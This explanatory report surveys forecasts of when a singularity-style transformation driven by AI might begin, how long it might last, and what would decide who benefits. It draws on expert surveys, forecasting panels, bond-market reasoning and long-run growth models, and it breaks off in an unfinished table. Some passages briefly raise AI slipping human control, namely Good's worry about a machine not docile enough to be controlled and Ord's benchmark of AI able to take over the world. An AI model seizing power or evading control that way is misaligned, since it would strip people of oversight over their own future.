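# How long a singularity-style transformation of humanity would take, and what would determine its social outcome

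## What is being forecast: the event, its beginning and its length

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that nobody living before it can predict what human life will be like afterwards. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be the cause, since a machine that was better than people at inventing things could also invent its own successor. Some think the change has already begun, some think it is a century away, and some think it will never come. An intermediate view is that it will take 50 to 100 years, which can mean either that little happens until late this century or early in the next, or that the change starts soon and takes two to four generations to finish.

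### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of a friend who had died the year before, recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. History seemed, in Ulam's paraphrase, to be "approaching some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam passed on no date, and intelligent machines do not come into the remark. (To a mathematician, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no value at all, finite or infinite. So the remark may have been more about unpredictability than about speed.)

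The American historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast before von Neumann and, unlike him, gave a date. In 1909, Adams extended the doubling rate of coal output to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument rests on the unstated assumption that improvements do not get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. Good thought it "more probable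 than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence with von Neumann's word "singularity". In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers that become aware, from large networks, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. He allowed unusually little time for the transformation that would follow. The old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", and he asked what the world would look like a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If people never managed to automate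 design work, hardware would level off, and the result would look like a golden age but also be the end of progress.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) described a slower transition than Vinge's, which could be over in a few months. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines rather than simply fall behind them. He thought growth would look almost vertical before the middle of the century, and in a later interview with Science Friday he stood by 2045. His transition would take about forty years, because he thought it was already in its early stages in 2005.

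People in the AI industry now use the word "singularity" routinely. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." His claim is about when the singularity begins and leaves its length open.

### What would have to change

People often mean different things by "transformation of humanity". In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) asked which features of the human condition are so basic that a change in them would count as a transformation by almost any standard. His list includes whether people alter their own biology enough to become "posthuman", whether machine intelligence surpasses ours, and whether the quality of life becomes radically better or worse.

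Four more concrete changes recur in forecasts. The first is the end of most paid work. Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work. The second is very long life, which Kurzweil described as living as long as we want. The third is altered bodies and minds. Kurzweil expected the machine part of human intelligence to eventually dwarf the biological part. The fourth is that AI might become the main decision-maker. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a tool of humankind than people are tools of rabbits.

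These changes could happen at different times. A country could stop needing most paid work while its citizens still died at 85. Anyone who gives a date for "the transformation" is therefore dating one or more of these changes, usually without saying which.

### Onset and duration

"50 to 100 years" can be read in more than one way, so this report distinguishes onset from duration. Onset is the date at which AI or another technology begins to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Duration is the time from onset until most people live under the new conditions.

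Kurzweil gives an example of the onset reading, in a forecast he disagreed with. He recalls a conference at Stanford in 2000 where several hundred AI experts discussed his prediction of human-level machines by 2029. In his account, which the web page *Ray Kurzweil* reproduces, about 80% of them agreed that such machines would come but thought it would take a hundred years. The percentage may be imprecise, since it rests on his memory of people who disagreed with him. The hundred years is the wait until the machines exist, and his account does not cover how long society would take to change afterward.

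Electricity is the standard example for estimating duration. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, cite historical work on American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after electricity was first used. That lag comes from one sector in one country, and forecasts that AI will need 50 years or more to remake a whole society assume a longer lag of the same kind. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the lag will carry over, because software spreads through the internet almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts people who tried a product, whereas the factory lag was the time between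 trying electricity and getting much out of it.

Two transformations that end in the same year can affect a person's life very differently. Suppose one begins in 2030 and lasts 70 years, while another begins in 2090 and lasts ten, so both end in 2100. A child born in 2020 would spend nearly her whole life in the first. In the second, she would have an ordinary career and retire before the upheaval began when she was 70.

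### Which stage a date belongs to

Many forecasts concern when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, will arrive. That is only a question about what a machine can do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security.

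Productivity statistics can change while people's lives stay much the same, so a forecast about humanity also needs a date for when human life changes. If we count deployment and its measurable effects as one stage, there are three stages: a capability exists, it changes the economy, and it changes human life. Onset is the point in the economic stage when the effects become large enough. Duration is the time from onset until the change in human life has reached most people.

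Forecasters who seem to contradict each other are often predicting the dates of different stages. Computer scientists mostly forecast capabilities and economists mostly forecast economic effects, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. The same split can appear within one group. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A newspaper could report either year as the date when AI overtakes humans. The wording of such questions also affects the answers, so the 69-year gap is not an estimate of how long deployment takes.

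According to Sarma and colleagues, some of the disagreement disappears once everyone says which stage they are forecasting, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Fisher and Severini argue that much of what remains is about history more than technology. On their account, people differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run. If so, better measurements of today's AI will narrow the disagreement only slowly, because a good part of it is about these broader questions.

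### Reading a forecast

A forecaster who names a single year usually means the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% interval is the range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true date, with a 10% chance that the date is earlier and a 10% chance that it is later.

A forecast's most likely year and its full range can give very different impressions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published his probabilities for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Although he is known for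 short timelines, he therefore gives a one-in-ten chance that the wait will be longer than 25 years. Ord's own interval, for AI with transformative effects, runs from 3 years to 100.

Adding the median onset to the median duration also does not generally give the median finishing date. If someone's median onset is 2035 and their median duration is 30 years, their median finishing date should usually be later than 2065, because onset and duration both have long tails on the late side and, if the two are independent, a delay in either one can push the end back.

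### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year, so it doubles at regular intervals. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. It produces about 2.7 times its starting output after 50 years and about 7 times after 100 years. Industrial countries have been through large changes of this kind before.

Transformative AI means AI whose effects compare with those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which would raise growth from 2% or 3% a year to 20% or 30%. At 30%, output rises a hundredfold in under 18 years, and grows as much in seven and a half years as it would in a century at 2%. Fifty years of 30% growth would multiply output by about half a million, which is a good reason to doubt that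 growth could stay that fast for so long. More likely, it would be slower or would reach some limit early.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose an economy starts at 2% growth and its growth rate doubles whenever its size does. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25. However many doublings there are, their total never passes 50 years, so the economy's size approaches infinity as year 50 approaches.

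| Years from the start | Size with steady 2% growth | Size when the growth rate rises with size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | no finite value |

This is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. No real economy can reach infinity, so growth must stop following the formula before year 50, and the formula can't be used to predict what would happen instead. The first 25 years look quite ordinary.

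Kurzweil, by contrast, says explicitly that growth rates in his singularity stay finite and only appear vertical to people without enhancements. He also describes a "knee" where an exponential curve turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no special bend, and the apparent knee moves when the graph is redrawn on a different scale.

Kurzweil's calculation bears directly on spans like 50 to 100 years. He once debated a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted that the work would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but he believed that the rate doubles every decade, so he expected it to take only 25. If the rate doubles smoothly, the answer is nearer 30, and 50 years of work takes about 22. Someone who thinks that progress is steady, or that the remaining problems are harder than the ones already solved, has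 no reason to shorten the hundred years.

### What "social outcome" means

None of these dates or growth rates determines who would be better off. Bostrom argues that the effects of a new technology depend on the order in which inventions arrive, law and culture, the choices of people and institutions, and luck. For AI, the social outcome depends on the answers to three questions.

Most adults now live on wages, their own or a relative's. Economists call the part of national income that pays for work the labour share, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. If machines did most of the work, the labour share could fall towards zero while total income rose sharply.

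Pension funds, states or a handful of founders might own nearly all the chips, data centres and robots, and the AI models that run on them.

The social outcome depends on who holds political power, because somebody has to be able to tax the owners, change the rules and enforce the changes. I. J. Good was already worried that this might not be a person. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

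The answers can differ. Someone living on a state grant has an income but owns nothing, and her position is only as safe as her influence over whoever sets the grant. A longer transformation also gives voters more chances to respond to what they see happening. One lasting 70 years would span about seventeen American presidential elections, compared with one or two for a transformation lasting five years.

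## Surveys, forecasting panels and market prices

The most direct way to estimate when a transformation will come is to ask people who work on AI or people with good forecasting records. Most questions in the big surveys are about what machines will be able to do by a given year. A few are about the economy, and hardly any are about how long the transformation would take once it began.

### What AI researchers have said since 2016

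The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years, and at every job within about 120. In a 2022 repeat with 738 researchers, the even-odds dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for jobs. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group reached 18,459 authors by email, and 2,778 (15%) answered. Their dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs, which were 13 and 48 years earlier than the forecasts made about a year before.

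One group of respondents was asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was asked when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second group's date should therefore be no later than the first group's, but it was decades later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. One possible cause is that the occupations group first had to consider several particular jobs, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind.

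AI Impacts also varied the question format, asking half the respondents to name a year for a given probability and the other half to give a probability for a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the raw answers from 2023.

| Question | Median answer, every task | Median answer, every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until the chance reaches 10% | 5 | 40 |
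| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Years until the chance reaches 90% | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, people asked to name a year put a 50% chance at 20 years, while people asked to name a probability gave only 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40. Whether the question is about tasks or occupations matters even more for a wait of 50 to 100 years. Among people asked for years, such a wait is the standard view for occupations but unlikely, though possible, for tasks.

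Adamczewski treats the two questions as wordings of one question and weights them equally. On that basis, the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048, 50% likely by 2073 and 80% likely by 2103. Counted from 2023, the last two dates are 50 and 80 years away, which is close to the 50-to-100-year view. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of feasibility by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For occupations, the experts' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average date represents few experts' views. The result also depends on how the probabilities are combined. Adamczewski takes the median where AI Impacts took the mean, and has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. With the mean, the 80% date for occupations alone is 2843.

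Journalists and academics who report a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

AI Impacts also asked briefly about what would happen once machines could do every task. The 298 respondents gave a median chance of 20% that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years, and 80% within thirty. The median chances that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession were 10% and 60% over the same periods. Most of these researchers therefore did not expect the sudden break that Vinge described, but they did expect something dramatic within a generation. The transformation of people's lives could take longer, because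 new inventions would still have to reach them.

The group surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. (The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward.) In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

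### A panel with a stricter definition

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. It also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

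The organisers defined AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists.

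The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These experts' even odds of AGI by 2050 assume that it arrives this century. Multiplying by the chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall odds reach 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person. The same calculation gives a 20% to 40% chance that AGI takes more than 50 years or never arrives.

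LEAP's question about social impact is closer to a question about onset. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

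Experts see about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, yet their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will exist by 2039. They may think AI can transform society without passing LEAP's demanding tests for AGI. Or they may have given a higher probability to "comparable to agriculture" because the phrase is vague and there is no agreed way to check it.

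Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 since the summer of 2025 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's had barely changed. More experts (57.5%) than members of the public (42%) expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. About two-thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

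### Strong AI and ordinary growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower, more quantitative question about what would happen to the American economy. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

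Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can write a decent literature review and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it does almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%.

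They then gave an overall forecast for the economy and a separate forecast assuming each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050 (for growth, the yearly average over 2045–2049).

| US measure | Recent figure | Economists, overall view | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
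| Share of wealth held by richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Economists attribute about half of the fall in labour force participation under rapid AI to AI itself, roughly 10 million jobs. They attribute most of the rest to an ageing population. The first three figures in their rapid column have precedents. Growth was as high after the Second World War, participation was as low before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in the late 1930s.

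*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives growth under rapid AI as 3.5% in its summary and "around 4%" in its abstract. The summary's figure covers only economists. The abstract's figure is for "experts" and probably combines the economists' 3.5% with the superforecasters' 4% and the AI experts' 5.3%.

At the economists' growth rates, a rapid-AI economy would be about 2.3 times its present size by 2050, but in the income row the median household is only about a quarter richer. Population growth explains part of the difference, and respondents forecast each measure separately, so their answers may not be fully consistent. Still, the AI experts expect faster growth and a lower median income than the economists do, which makes sense only if a large part of the gain goes to people who own assets.

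When economists explained in writing why they forecast 3.5% growth even with machines that outdo people at most tasks, they most often mentioned delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity, and power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build. Some respondents pointed out that human labour would remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. Trade wars, ageing and lower immigration would reduce growth, however much AI added, and output would also suffer if millions of people stopped working. Several economists noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

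That last point is weaker than the others, because no developed economy has had the machines in the rapid scenario either. Karger and colleagues also concede that people may have anchored on the historical data displayed prominently on their website. The economists were uncertain, too. Under rapid AI, the median economist's 80% interval for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, and for participation from 45.5% to 61%. Even so, no group's median growth forecast came near the 30% a year that would count as transformative.

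The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. More than 80% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from economists expecting different growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement over which scenario was likely.

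Some of the apparent disagreement about economics in 2050 could still be disagreement about AI, for two reasons. People may have pictured different machines under the same label, as the paper acknowledges. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, so any forecast for 2050 includes an unstated guess about twenty more years of progress.

The scenario percentages are also easy to misread. Respondents judged which description experts would consider closest to the world in 2030, so "rapid" could be the closest match even if some of the listed feats had not happened. LEAP used similar scenarios, and *Introducing LEAP* reported that its average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the wording and presentation of that result. The post also cites the institute's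 2023 survey on existential risk, in which different wording changed people's probabilities by a factor of 750,000.

Economists and the public disagreed much more about what governments should do than about what would happen. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 13.7% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Support for a basic income of $1,000 a month was closer, at 37.4% of economists and 47.9% of the public. Many respondents thought rapid progress would make such policies more likely to pass.

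### Individual forecasters

Some individuals publish a full probability distribution and explain their reasoning. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition is closer to the onset of the transformation than most. He gives such AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than a century. He argues that anyone outside the debate should be about as uncertain as this, because well-informed people disagree and nobody can tell in advance which of them is right.

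Kokotajlo's forecast dates moved considerably during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. By August, he gave a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November, a group that includes Kokotajlo said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI would probably replace those researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

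The main cause was a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. The group took this as a reason to shorten its timelines, but the model's low estimate is also a reason to treat its forecasts with caution.

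Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Companies may need data from the rest of the world that faster AI research cannot supply before they can get from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. People with long timelines were already sceptical about that step, and the METR report contains no new evidence about it.

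The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast the same month. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects it by 2030. Patel gives the speed of AI's advance in mathematics as a major reason in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has long been one of the more cautious forecasters who follow AI closely. His median for the full automation of remote work used to be 2045. In a debate on 27 November 2026, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. So even a cautious member of this group has a median only about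 14 years away. But the group is self-selected, since people who thought advanced AI was a century away would probably not have chosen to spend their time forecasting it.

### How good are these people at forecasting?

Selection affects the large surveys as well. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may attract those most optimistic about the field. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (about 3%) finished. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, which changed little, but these weights cannot correct for differences in interest in AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolved quickly, and nobody has a record of forecasting AGI.

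People do have a forecasting record on smaller questions about AI, and recently they have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. Todd, who works at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. In August 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test made of very hard mathematics problems. His prediction was higher than most people expected, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

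LEAP's spring round had a similar problem. The panel forecast METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the round opened. Before the round closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

The forecasts about mathematics were even further off. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 81%. AI solved one about a year after the survey.

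According to Todd, company leaders erred slightly in the opposite direction, since what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports a worse record for the most prominent public predictions. By September 2026, it had settled five of them and marked four as wrong, including the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is striking that the only success was on a test, although five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample.

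Forecasters have done better on the economy as a whole. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI's help, so their errors were not limited to the technology itself. Still, the record gives more reason to bring LEAP's date for AGI forward than to raise the economists' growth forecasts. LEAP's panellists also gave that date months before the METR report and AI's successes in mathematics.

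Short-term accuracy does not settle who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later.

### What interest rates imply

People who lend money for thirty years can lose much more by being wrong than survey respondents can. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that bond prices therefore contain a forecast.

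The argument from market prices concerns the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save today and may prefer to borrow. If most people expect this, they will want to borrow more and lend less, which raises the real rate. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody also has little reason to save, so expecting either outcome pushes the rate up. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

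A standard formula for the real rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With 1% impatience, no risk of extinction, 2% growth and γ equal to 1, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%. When Chow and his co-authors first published the argument in early 2023, long-term real rates in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

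That conclusion holds for investors who are nearly certain, but a moderate probability would be hard to detect in bond yields. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in thirty years and yields 2%, and its buyers come to think there is a 10% chance that AI will have made the payment worthless to them by then, because they are dead or extremely rich. They should pay 10% less for it. Spread over thirty years, that discount raises the yield by less than 0.4 percentage points, and real rates often move that much for other reasons, such as government borrowing. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield only to about 4.4%. The economists' rapid scenario would also be hard to detect in bond prices, since one extra point of growth adds only about one point to the rate.

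Investors may also be badly informed. Bond traders had no special insight into AI in 2023, and the people who did controlled a tiny part of the world's savings. A fund that thinks the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds and profit when other investors change their minds, which could happen well before advanced AI arrives. But if that takes ten years, the fund may run out of money or clients first.

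Another objection is that the formula assumes everyone shares in the boom. A worker who expects AI to take her job and doubts that the state will support her has good reason to save more now, as does anyone who thinks only owners will do well afterwards. Their saving pushes the real rate down, so the rate can be low even when investors expect AI soon, if they also fear what it will do to wages.

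## The record of economic growth over thousands of years

Economic growth has sped up over the long run. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Bond traders and most economists base their expectations on the last century or two, in which rich economies have grown by a few per cent a year. Some researchers conclude from the longer record that growth is likely to speed up again, and they have tried to estimate when using only the historical figures.

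### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the best-known explanation of the speed-up. Any number of people can use an idea such as crop rotation, while a small field can support only one family. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use each invention.

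Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. When an invention raised incomes above subsistence, the population grew until crowding on the land pushed incomes back down.

With the amount of land fixed, total output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1). For it to stay at subsistence, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is the inventiveness of the average person. Putting these together gives

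growth rate of population = g·p / (1−α)

So the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

Kremer's figures roughly fit this. In 10,000 BC, about 4 million people were alive and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2% a year. The population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is useful evidence because many things besides population have changed over 12,000 years.

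One objection is that inventions get harder to make. Kremer considers a version of his model in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If landowners receive a third of output, the growth rate of population then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth is slower but still hyperbolic.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a curve of this kind and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that they were evidently joking about the day. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

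### A few sudden changes of speed

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth has mostly been steady, with rare jumps to a much faster rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he calls each steady period a growth mode. The table shows his preferred version, from a 2000 revision.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Dominant from | Doublings of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
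| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The last row looks odd because Hanson thought the change from farming to industry was so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it. Output was doubling about every 15 years, and he expected this to shorten towards six years. His formula implies that growth would reach about 5.5% a year by 2020 and keep rising. Growth actually averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, so this version's forecast was too high. A simpler version, which gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, does better, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry that is hard to interpret.

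The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every one to two weeks. A simpler version of this estimate gives a doubling time between under three weeks and four years.

To estimate when the jump would come, Hanson assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which would make the next mode overdue. He also counts the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, in which brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. Sixteen doublings of the industrial economy would take us to about 2075. Other ways of counting in the original paper give dates from 1963 to 2162.

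Hanson's other early estimates also varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he thought a faster mode might come within about 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he estimated roughly a century and a half from a different argument, about the supply of investment capital. In the abstract of the final version of his growth-modes paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. That level of confidence seems about right for a pattern based on two jumps, or three if the growth of brains is included.

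### One smooth curve

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC. The formula, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), is roughly

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a small allowance for things wearing out. B measures how strongly growth rises with size, and Roodman estimates it at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

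The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Roodman ran the model many times from 10,000 BC to produce alternative histories. In one of them, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in some it still hasn't by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The range doesn't account for the possibility that growth no longer follows the model's formula. The date also depends on the choice of data.

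| Data | Median date of infinite output |
| --- | --- |
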